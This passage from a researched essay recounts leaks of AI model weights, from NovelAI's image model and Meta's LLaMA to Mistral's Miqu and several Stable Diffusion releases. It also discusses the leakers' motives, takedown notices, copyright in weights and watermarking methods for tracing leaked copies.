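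Two popular free models were accused of coming from the leak. One was Anything V3, the subject of the thread about piracy. An anonymous user there posted Anlatan's notices to Google as proof and said that the model's publisher had confessed. Other users dismissed this as spam and pointed out that Anlatan had sent the publisher nothing. The notices do not support the accusation, since they are about the notebooks and do not mention Anything V3. The other model was AbyssOrangeMix. An account called githubLEAKnovelai claimed that its published recipe listed the leaked file as an ingredient. A recipe is better evidence because anyone can read it, but the account existed to make such accusations, and its claim remains unproven. NovelAI's weights quite likely ended up in many of the free anime models of the following years, but proving it for any one of them would take a published recipe or a careful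 comparison of the weights.

### NovelAI afterwards

Anlatan does not seem to have published an estimate of what the theft cost it. It must have lost some subscribers to the free copy, and it spent staff time on the notices, but the business survived and grew. NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) thanks customers for letting it enlarge its team and its research. A company would not discuss its losses in a birthday message to customers, so Anlatan's products are better evidence.

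In November 2023 the company released its third image model, V3. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) says V3 was built on SDXL, a newer and larger version of Stable Diffusion, and trained on about 6 million tagged pictures from "crowd-sourced platforms". People using the stolen model at home now had a worse model than subscribers did. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a Q&A by users, includes the questions "Will this model leak?" and "Is local dead???" Home users could connect the web UI to V3, but only by sending requests to the company's servers, and unlimited standard-size pictures cost $25 through its service.

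The company later stopped relying on Stability AI's models as well. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes V5, its latest, as an entirely original model that took 268,000 hours of training on Nvidia's B200 chips. That is far more computing than the original Stable Diffusion needed on the much slower A100.

On 20 August 2024, more than 22 months after the break-in, NovelAI put the weights of its first anime model on Hugging Face as *nai-anime-v1-full*. The page described it as the company's oldest anime model and allowed research and personal use. NovelAI gave no reason for the release and did not mention the theft. The break-in came only three days after the image service opened, so this model was almost certainly among the files taken. NovelAI has since published its second model on similar terms. The company lost very little by giving the first model away at that point, because anyone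 determined to get it had been able to since 2022 and the company was selling something much better.

The release gave hobbyists a lawful copy of a model that many of them already had. It did not settle the argument over the merges, because the licence prohibits commercial use and requires adapted versions to be shared on the same terms. A paid service that runs a merge containing NovelAI's weights would still need the company's permission.

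## LLaMA in 2023: Meta's research model on 4chan

Five months after the NovelAI theft, LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, appeared on 4chan as a torrent. Nobody has publicly identified the first uploader, whose motive, like the NovelAI intruder's, is unclear. But several people helped spread the files under their own names, and one of them, the independent researcher Shawn Presser, explained at length why he thought this was right.

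### Weights for researchers who applied

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted models small enough for researchers without huge computers to study. To make up for their size, it trained them on a lot of text, 1.4 trillion tokens for each of the two largest. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, which runs on a single data-centre chip, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many tests.

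Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups. They applied through an online form, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. Approved applicants received a link to download the weights, so they had the whole model on their own machines.

Meta had recently had a bad experience with a more open release. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, writes that Meta's researchers released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, in November 2022. It cited papers that did not exist and listed the benefits of eating crushed glass, and the researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. When someone asked why LLaMA was restricted, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

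80 Level, a website for game developers, reported complaints from industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts that Meta had turned down their applications for access to the model for no apparent reason.

### The first uploader

On 2 or 3 March 2023 (accounts differ), a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of LLaMA in a discussion thread for people who role-play with chatbots. Someone then filed a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. It added the torrent link beside the link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about having to apply. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives its title as "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A second pull request offered another set of weights.

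Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the files had come from. Its spokesperson told Vice only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

A commenter on Slashdot's story *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the pull request had stayed on Meta's page for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. This seems unlikely, because Meta was already asking websites to remove copies, and neglect is a simpler explanation for the pull request staying up.

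The uploader included in the torrent the personal download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. Presser, who found the link, concluded that the leaker was an outside researcher, not a Meta employee, and expected Meta to identify the leaker by checking the link against its records. Meta does not seem to have publicly named anyone. Even if it found the applicant, that person might have shared the files with a friend who posted them.

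Llamanon gave no known reason for the leak. The pull request comes closest, since it mocks the idea of asking permission, but llamanon may not have written it. Llamanon may have believed that everyone should have the model, or may just have wanted to give the chatbot hobbyists in the thread something better to play with. Resentment of the form is less likely if llamanon was the approved applicant, because they had got access through it. Leaving the link in the torrent looks careless, which suggests that the uploader had not prepared to answer for the leak publicly. The first leak of LLaMA therefore can't be counted as a leak on principle.

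### Shawn Presser and llama-dl

Presser had helped start EleutherAI, the group that Leahy later worked with, and had compiled Books3, a collection of books for training language models. He described his part in the leak in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and posted the full transcript under his account name, shawwn (2023).

Presser started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the applicant's link. It still worked and fetched LLaMA directly from Meta's servers. He announced this on Twitter and put a short script on GitHub that downloaded all four models, 219 gigabytes in total, in under two hours. Meta shut off the link about two hours after his announcement.

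By then it was about 2 a.m. and Presser was partying with friends. At first he accepted that it was over, but then he went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Most such services charge for every gigabyte people download, which could have cost him thousands of dollars, but Cloudflare's did not. He changed the script to use his copy, and his announcement soon had more than 140,000 views.

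Presser could say that he had merely noticed that Meta had left the link working. Hosting a copy was different, because he knew by then that Meta objected and he was distributing the files himself. Although the files were already circulating, the copy was a leak on principle, because Meta had not authorised it and Presser justified it by a belief in access.

Shawwn gave his reasons on the page for the download tool, *llama-dl*, and signed it with his full name. He thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He acknowledged the comparison with letting random people experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, and answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He thought AI might become dangerous within the next ten years, so his belief in openness had a limit, but he did not say how anyone would recognise it.

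He also argued that his opinion hardly mattered because determined people could use the torrent anyway. That fits poorly with his comment to The Verge that he found it "very gratifying" to think that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA through his tool. The tool did matter, because it made a slow download quick and was much easier to find than a post on 4chan.

His last argument was that people had once called the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 dangerous, and four years later nobody cared about it. The excitement over that model had made him take machine learning seriously. Leahy had held back his copy of GPT-2 so that caution would become normal before it was needed, but Presser concluded that warnings of this kind had been wrong and that he could discount the next one. The harmlessness of GPT-2 is weak evidence about the safety of a much better model.

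Presser was equally open about his less principled motives. He was impatient to try the largest model, found the idea of copying it "too enticing", and liked doing things that got attention on Twitter. These motives fit his conduct, and he does not seem to have made any money from the copy. He recognised that using a link meant for someone else might be illegal, but considered the risk small because he thought Meta would harm its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for using something it advertised as open source.

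Presser also made the leaked model work better. Many early users had thought LLaMA was poor, and he traced this to the settings in Meta's sample code. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and separate code called the sampler picks one. The "temperature" setting controls how often the sampler picks an unlikely token, and Presser thought Meta had set it too high. Meta had also left out a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, so the model kept repeating itself. After he corrected the settings and published the new sampler, he thought LLaMA came very close to GPT-3.

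Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, favoured open models but did not welcome the leak. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, she said it would damage trust between companies and the academics with whom they shared their work, and would "make it harder for people to release things". Her objection is harder for a believer in openness to dismiss than a warning about spam, because she shares the goal and argues that leaks work against it.

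### Meta's takedown notices

Within days, Meta began asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, claiming that LLaMA was Meta's property and that "all or most" of the project's forks, the copies other users had made, infringed Meta's rights to the same extent (Meta, 2023). GitHub applies such a claim to every copy when there are more than a hundred, so it acted against all 403 repositories in the network at once. Anlatan, by contrast, had listed the 23 NovelAI copies one by one.

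This removed 403 repositories but not the weights. The repositories contained a script that downloaded the weights from Presser's storage account, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

Presser then drafted a counter-notice, a formal request that a website restore removed material. A chatbot seems to have written it to his instructions. The draft, dated 31 March, accepted the jurisdiction of a federal court but still had blanks for his name and address. Under American law, a website that receives a counter-notice normally restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. Sending it would therefore have left Meta to sue if it wanted to keep the material off the site. No court seems to have ruled on copyright in LLaMA's weights as a result.

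The draft gave four reasons why LLaMA could not be copyrighted:

- Meta had trained it on publicly available data, most of it in the public domain.
- Neural networks learn facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect.
- The information in the weights could not be separated from the way they express it. Copyright law calls this "merger" and does not protect an expression that is the only way to state an idea.
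- The weights are the functional product of mathematical procedures, with no creative expression in them.

The first of these misdescribes the data. Anyone can read a publicly available web page, but its author usually still owns the copyright. The last is the serious argument, and lawyers have since made a version of it.

### Who owns the copyright in weights?

American copyright protects works by human authors, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register much purely AI-generated material because no human had creative control over it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper on the limits that AI companies place on users, suggests that the same reasoning may exclude a model's weights. Developers choose a network's design and its training data, but an automatic procedure then sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

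Developers, however, shape the result by selecting the data, the algorithm and the settings, and sometimes by training a model to take a particular point of view. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) described whether these choices amount to authorship as an open question. Compiled software is also a file of numbers produced by a machine, and copyright protects it. A user raised this objection in an online discussion with cosmojg, who had argued that weights are the product of an automated process. The usual answer is that compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody first writes a model in another form.

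No American court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that this left in place the refusal to register purely AI-generated works. The outcome only indirectly supports the argument that weights are unprotected, because people make hundreds of decisions in building a model like LLaMA.

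Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had a model that transformed users' pictures, and a rival used the model's structure and parameters in its own app. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, not copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). A competitor who copies a model may therefore be liable in China, but the ruling is less clearly useful against a hobbyist who gives one away.

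A separate dispute concerns whether weights contain copies of the works in the training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the American statute and case law "largely unhelpful" and expect courts to say that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. In Europe, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, but within days a Munich court held that fixing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproduction, as The Decoder reported.

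Someone who defends leaks because AI companies took the public's writing might welcome the Munich view, but it would also weaken a leaker's legal position. If the weights contain copies of books, whoever uploads them may infringe the authors' rights as well as any the company has.

If copyright doesn't protect weights, developers can still rely on contracts, which The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls the last real line of defence. A contract gives Meta a claim against an approved applicant who broke the terms, but not against the thousands of people who never agreed to them. The same limit would apply to conditions on open-weight models, such as NovelAI's ban on commercial use of its old anime model. Takedown notices work in the meantime because websites generally remove material without waiting for the legal question to be settled.

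### What people built in the first weeks

The largest LLaMA normally needed a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which few hobbyists could afford. By 5 March one user had run it on a single A100, rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing each weight at lower precision so the model took up less memory, a technique called quantisation. Others had run the smallest version on a gaming graphics card, and even on an ordinary processor alone.

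A free program called llama.cpp made this much easier. In an April post on the project, Justine (2023) explained a change that let the program load the weights much faster. Justine also told new users to request access from Meta, so at least some of the people who made LLaMA easier to use still pointed others to the official route.

LLaMA could only continue a text and had not been trained to answer questions. Researchers at Stanford University, who had obtained the weights from Meta legitimately, fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. They released a public demonstration but withheld Alpaca's weights. Vicuna, another chatbot derived from LLaMA, followed. On Vicuna's Hugging Face page, a user named edmundronald started a discussion titled *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?* and asked for a copy that would be harder to remove. Another user guessed that edmundronald was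 worried about a takedown notice from Meta.

By 19 April other developers had combined Vicuna with an image-processing model to make LLaVA, a chatbot that could discuss pictures. Willison (2023) was impressed by the demonstration. He noted that LLaVA's creators had derived their training data from OpenAI's GPT-4, which made OpenAI's terms of use relevant as well as Meta's licence.

Meta's scheme might have produced Alpaca without the leak. The leak let people without a university affiliation or approval do the same kind of work. VentureBeat concluded that the leak, rather than Meta's release, first gave developers around the world full access to a GPT-quality model.

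### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little it had done to protect it, and accused the company of failing to assess the risk in any meaningful way.

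They had compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note pretending to be a person's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison fairly described what the public now had, but it is weaker evidence about Meta's care in training, because LLaMA was a base model for researchers and ChatGPT was a finished product with safeguards added. Anyone building a product from LLaMA could add such safeguards, but nobody could make everyone else who had the weights do so.

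The senators cited only mild examples of misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demo after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also conceded in their letter that open models help outsiders find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

The most useful question that the senators asked Meta to answer by 15 June was whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. With either, a leak could have given outsiders only access to the model rather than a copy of it. But researchers could not have altered the model freely, which would have prevented some of the research that Meta wanted.

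Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not seem to have published a written reply. The day after the letter, Senator Hawley proposed that companies working on generative AI models should need a licence, according to his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*.

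Several experts thought the senators had picked the wrong target. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, saw the letter as intimidation, a way to discourage open models without passing a law. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not think releasing LLaMA was an unacceptable risk, because it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He also pointed to Falcon, a better model that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released, and thought LLaMA had made little difference to how fast such models spread. He may be right about the long run, but between March and June the leaked files gave people something they could not get elsewhere.

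### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. Anyone could use it for research or business, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. (The French company Mistral later trained Miqu, a model that leaked in 2024, from Llama 2.) The release of Llama 2 followed the LLaMA leak, but that does not prove that the leak forced Meta to release it.

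The best evidence for this is Goldman's account, based on interviews with the people involved. LeCun told her that Meta's leaders were surprised by how many developers wanted the leaked model. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer urging them to open-source it, and the leaders debated the question in weekly calls until Zuckerberg decided. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that trying to restrict LLaMA had felt "a bit like Swiss cheese".

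But Meta had already been leaning toward openness. LeCun had made it something of a condition of joining in 2013, and earlier models had been open, so the restricted LLaMA was the exception. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams were arguing over the risks of open-sourcing before a late January 2023 meeting, where Zuckerberg announced that he had made his decision and would hold weekly meetings on AI. If that decision covered open-sourcing, it came more than a month before the leak. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said immediately after the leak that it would keep its open research practices.

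Meta also had a commercial reason. Companies that sell access to their models lose customers when they give the weights away, but Meta makes its money in other ways and stood to gain if outside developers improved its models for free.

The leak probably strengthened the position of people inside Meta who already wanted to publish. The evidence for how much it mattered is largely the recollection of LeCun, who was one of them. Any effect wasn't permanent. In 2025 senior members of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory discussed abandoning the company's most powerful open model in favour of a closed one, according to a New York Times report quoted by Siegler.

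### Predictions and results

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, gave the most specific warning, telling people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had argued with Leahy over GPT-2 while at OpenAI, was more cautious. As quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he wrote that nobody knew everything such models could do, and that each additional one in circulation was another roll of the dice.

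Others doubted that the leak would lead to much misuse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, observed that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but no cases had been documented. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped to build a widely used anti-spam system, said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He also had a commercial interest in the question, because he now ran a company that made open models.

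The prediction about spam is difficult to check because a fraudulent email carries no sign of which model wrote it, and criminals could use ChatGPT throughout. By June the senators, who were looking for examples, had found Tinder profiles and a faulty chatbot. From July anyone could download Llama 2, so most later misuse of Meta's models would have been possible without the leak. That includes the most serious case in Goldman's account, a Reuters report of November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

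Biderman feared that leaks would make companies less willing to share their models. That did not happen at Meta in the short term, since Meta went from restricted weights to public ones within five months. Other companies may have become less willing, but a decision not to share a model with researchers usually leaves no public record.

Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and guessed that within two years people would have something like ChatGPT on their own laptops. A rough version was running on laptops within weeks. The argument that the leak helped safety research is weaker. Academics could already apply to Meta for access, so the leak mainly helped hobbyists and applicants Meta had turned down, and the best-known results of those first weeks were chatbots and faster software. Four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama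 2, a better model that everyone could lawfully study.

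## Miqu in 2024 and other leaks by early-access partners

In January 2024 an unreleased language model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral had given it to a few customers, and within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of one of them had leaked it. Outsiders therefore know more about how this model got out than about how LLaMA or NovelAI's image model did, but they still do not know why the employee leaked it.

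### An anonymous upload

An account called miqudev uploaded the model as miqu-1-70b on 26 January, according to its file history. VentureBeat put the release at about 28 January and reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The files may therefore have been online for two days before many people noticed them.

The page offered three quantised versions of the model, ready to run at home in llama.cpp, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so the largest file kept between five and six bits per weight and the smallest about three.

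The description on the Hugging Face page, *miqu 70b*, is mostly practical advice, such as which settings to leave alone, and gives no reason for the release. It calls the model the first in a "potential series", but miqudev does not seem to have released another. The main clue to the model's origin was that miqudev listed Mistral's prompt format, the layout that a user's message to the model has to follow.

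The model's performance made people curious. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

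Some users suspected that Mistral itself had secretly leaked the model, a reasonable guess because the company liked unusual launches. According to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*, it had released Mixtral as a bare torrent and published an explanation three days later. It also offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its API. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

On 31 January, Mensch wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" was to blame and that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Mistral had wanted to start working with a few customers quickly, so it had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. It finished the main training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The leaked model was therefore about four months old, and Mensch said the company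 had made good progress since.

Press reports described him joking on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He also proposed an edit to the page under that title, and miqudev accepted it. The description now opens with the words "Leaked from" above a large logo drawn in text characters.

### How a watermark can identify a leaker

Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or say that it had led Mistral to the customer. With only a few customers, the company might have found the source by asking them.

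A watermark identifies a leaker only if each recipient's copy carries a different one and the owner keeps a list of who received which. If all copies carry the same mark, the owner can show that a leaked model is its own but cannot tell who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a technical paper on tracing leaked models, treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving later changes to the model as separate abilities, and lists earlier methods that have only some of them.

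A mark for tracing a leaked model has to be in the weights. Some watermarks for AI-written text depend on the sampler, which anyone who has the weights can replace. An owner can make small changes to the weights and look for them later in a leaked file. The owner can also train the model to give odd answers to secret questions, then use those questions to test a suspicious online service without seeing the file.

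The owner of an image generator can adjust certain layers according to a code for each recipient, so that a decoding program can read the code from the pictures the model makes. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such methods usually need no retraining for each new copy, which makes it practical to mark every customer's copy.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to trace a leaked copy to its recipient using secret questions. The owner writes a long list of questions and decides at random, for each question and each copy, whether that copy will learn the special answer. With 1,000 questions and a chance of one half, each copy learns about 500 special answers. If a copy leaks, the owner asks it all 1,000 questions and, for each special answer it gives, adds a point to every recipient whose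 copy had learned that answer. The source scores about 500, while any other recipient scores about 250 because its copy shares about half of those answers by chance.

The random assignment also helps if two recipients compare their copies and suppress any answer that only one of them gives. The combined model would still give the roughly 250 special answers that both copies had learned, so each of the two would score about 250 and everyone else about 125. According to the paper, a copy needs at least 500 special answers on average to be secure against collusion.

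*BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several participants train together, each receiving a copy marked so that leaks can be traced. When participants averaged the weights of their copies, a basic marking method could no longer trace the leak reliably. Training the marks to withstand averaging made tracing more reliable, and mostly still worked when participants mixed whole layers from different copies instead. But a participant could also leak a copy from earlier in training, when the model was slightly worse and its mark weaker.

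Quantisation can also interfere with a watermark. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, describes a watermark that works at full precision and stays hidden once the weights are rounded to eight bits. There is no evidence that Mistral used this method. Mensch's statement does not make clear whether Mistral or the employee quantised the leaked copy. If the employee did, Mistral's watermark must have survived the rounding.

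Even a perfect watermark identifies only the recipient of the copy. If a whole company shares one copy, the watermark cannot distinguish one employee from another, or an employee from a hacker who broke in. Mensch must have had some other reason to blame an employee, such as an enquiry by the customer or a confession. A watermark also does not reveal the leaker's motive or stop anyone from copying the file. It may deter people who know about it beforehand, and with his remark Mensch told later customers that Mistral watermarked its models.

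### Why Mistral answered mildly

Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model, and it does not seem to have publicly named the customer or the employee. Mensch has not explained why, but there are several likely reasons. The model was old and Mistral had better ones. Suing or naming a customer would have worried other customers. Meta's takedown notices had removed hundreds of LLaMA repositories from GitHub without recovering the weights, and Mistral was no more likely to recover its own.

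The leak was also good publicity, because it showed that an old Mistral model could compete with the best. Mensch ended his statement by telling people to "stay tuned". Mistral had won admirers by releasing its models as torrents, so it would have looked foolish trying to suppress one.

Officially releasing the leaked model would have been more complicated. A commenter on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model that started from Llama 2 could not be released under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence Mistral used for Mixtral. Meta's terms for Llama 2 would still apply.

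Users noticed how calm Mistral was. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked the site to remove the files out of respect for Mistral, arguing that leaving them up would set a precedent that discouraged other companies from sharing models. Stella Biderman had the same worry about LLaMA. Another user replied that Llama 2 would not exist without the first LLaMA leak, which is more than the evidence supports. One long post defended the leak in the name of "open access to knowledge" and described keeping the model up as a statement against locking the technology in a corporate vault. Others said they were sharing it by torrent or would upload it again.

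These arguments for leaking on principle came from people who had downloaded the model. Nothing links them to miqudev, who made no such argument on the page. The account's conduct suggests somebody who liked the model and wanted others to use it properly, which fits pride in having a secret as well as it fits a belief in openness. Mensch called the leaker "over-enthusiastic" but did not say whether the enthusiasm was for open AI or for this model. Mistral also had an interest in making the affair sound harmless. The motive is unknown, although the source is better established than in most leaks.

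### What others did with Miqu

A user called 152334H converted the largest file back to 16 bits per weight. According to *miqu-1-70b-sf*, the conversion started from the quantised file, so it could not restore the precision that rounding had removed. But it put the weights into a format that people could use for fine-tuning and merging. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is one of the fine-tuned versions.

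152334H also attached a licence that forbade merging the model with others without permission, even though 152334H did not own the weights. A user called wolfram published several larger models built from Miqu, including one that combined it with a different model. Another used only Miqu, stacking three overlapping blocks of 40 layers from the original 80 to make a model with 120 layers.

On that model's page, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram defended distributing leaked weights by arguing that AI models exist only because companies train them on people's work, mostly without express consent, so it is fair for the public to have free access to the result. Extending Swartz's manifesto from academic papers to AI models requires this extra claim. wolfram also stated as fact that nobody can own the copyright in weights, a question American courts have not settled, and encouraged readers to use Mistral's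 newer official models.

Wolfram redistributed the weights without Mistral's permission and justified it by a belief in access, so the merges count as leaks on principle, like Shawn Presser's copy of LLaMA. They are not evidence of why the first person leaked Miqu. Not everyone in the community agreed with wolfram. In another discussion on Hugging Face, one user called it "completely utterly wrong" to use a leaked model, and another thought Mistral would spend less on training a better one than on suing everybody. The leaked model remained easy to get. Featherless, a commercial hosting service, lists the converted version as *miqu 1 70b sf* and runs it for its customers.

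### Stable Diffusion on 4chan, August 2022

Unusually, Mistral publicly traced a leak of weights to a partner, but partners were a likely source in other cases. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people a developer trusts with a model. The copy of LLaMA on 4chan contained an approved applicant's download link, and Fortune (2026) reported that a contractor's access helped a group reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

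Stable Diffusion, the image generator that NovelAI later adapted, leaked in similar circumstances. In August 2022 Stability AI began letting researchers it had approved download the weights from Hugging Face. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company promised a public release soon. Just over a thousand researchers had access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

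The files reportedly reached 4chan before the public release on 22 August. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August and records that users made fake pornographic pictures of celebrities. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch report, but Mostaque's later remark about a leak after the academic release supports it.

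Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and no statement of motive is known. Belief in openness is a weak explanation, because Stability AI had promised to publish the same model and did so a few days later. The leaker may have doubted that promise, but impatience or a wish to impress 4chan would explain the timing at least as well. The leak harmed the people shown in fake pictures made with the early copies. Most later abuse would have happened anyway, because Stability AI published the model without the filters that earlier systems used to block images of public figures.

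### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022

Two months later, Stability AI accused Runway, which makes video and image software, of leaking Stability's property, then withdrew the accusation. Runway had published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face on 20 October as *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022), and Stability AI asked the site to take it down as a leak. A Hugging Face employee flagged the page as disputed, said that the site did not know what the two companies had agreed, and asked both to explain themselves in public.

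Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, denied any breach of intellectual property in the *Legal issue(s)* thread. He wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, had developed the model, and he thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of that openly licensed work.

Stability AI's August announcement supports part of this, since it credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project. The company's lawyers soon told Hugging Face that they were withdrawing the request, and the site closed the discussion. The lawyers gave no reason there. One participant guessed that Stability AI had misunderstood the licence and then realised how bad the publicity would be.

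Runway was a co-developer that claimed the right to publish, unlike a tester who uploads a borrowed copy. The two companies may have agreed privately to wait, as some users suspected, but no such agreement is public. The case was a dispute between collaborators over who could publish their joint work, not a theft, and the company that complained gave way.

Some users made a broader argument about the licence. One reasoned that version 1.5 was a further-trained version of an openly licensed model, so anybody could distribute it and nobody could steal it, and thought the same applied to NovelAI's leaked models. But the licence allowed people to share what they built from Stable Diffusion without requiring it. NovelAI could therefore keep its fine-tuned weights private, and nobody had the right to break in and take them.

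Valenzuela signed his statement and attributed the release to Runway's mission "to empower anyone to create the impossible". This is much better evidence of motive than an anonymous upload, though it is also a company's description of itself. Runway gained attention by publishing a model that many people were waiting for. Several users thanked it for ignoring what they saw as Stability AI's wish to restrict explicit images before the release, but Valenzuela did not cite that as a reason.

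### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

Stability AI tried early access again with SDXL, the larger image model on which NovelAI later built its V3. Customers could use a preview, version 0.9, through the company's ClipDrop service, and researchers could apply for the weights under the *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*, which allowed research but not commercial use. The company planned to release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

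Civitai (2023), a website where hobbyists share image models, kept a running log of the leak. By 7 July testers and some community creators had the model, and it had leaked to torrent sites. Civitai had uploaded a copy but kept it closed until Stability AI gave permission. It also warned that people were passing off malicious files as SDXL. Someone who downloads a leaked model from a stranger has no official copy to check it against. Civitai advised never opening a suspicious file in the older .ckpt format, which can contain code that runs when the file loads. The .safetensors format that Stability AI used stores only the weights.

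On 9 July Civitai found that anyone could download version 0.9 from Hugging Face, still under the research terms. It found no announcement from Stability AI. Two days later people had to apply again, but the company was accepting every application. Stability AI probably loosened access because the leak had made the restriction nearly pointless, though it may only have been preparing for the general release, due on 18 July.

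The leaker might have been a tester, a creator or an approved researcher, and nobody seems to have come forward. As with the first Stable Diffusion, the developer was about to give the model away, and this leak came less than two weeks early. There is no evidence that the leaker acted on principle.

### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

The last case, Llama 3.1 405B, is the least certain. Meta published the weights of the model, its largest until then, on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models the research group tracked at the time. The newsletter GenAI360 reported on release day, in *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, that somebody had allegedly leaked the model on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before.

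Accounts differ on where the leak came from. Longport, a financial news site, traced it to the GitHub page of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Longport probably meant the model's test results, because it reported the leak alongside their early appearance, and the model itself takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, far more than anyone would normally keep on GitHub. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* also mentions a leaked GitHub repository, which had gone offline by the time that article was written.

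A cloud company needs a model in advance to offer it on release day, so Microsoft may well have had an early copy. That does not show that one of its employees leaked the weights. The terms on which Meta shared the model early are not public. GenAI360 discussed the episode as one of the week's accidents, and if someone made a page visible too soon by mistake, the leak had no motive.

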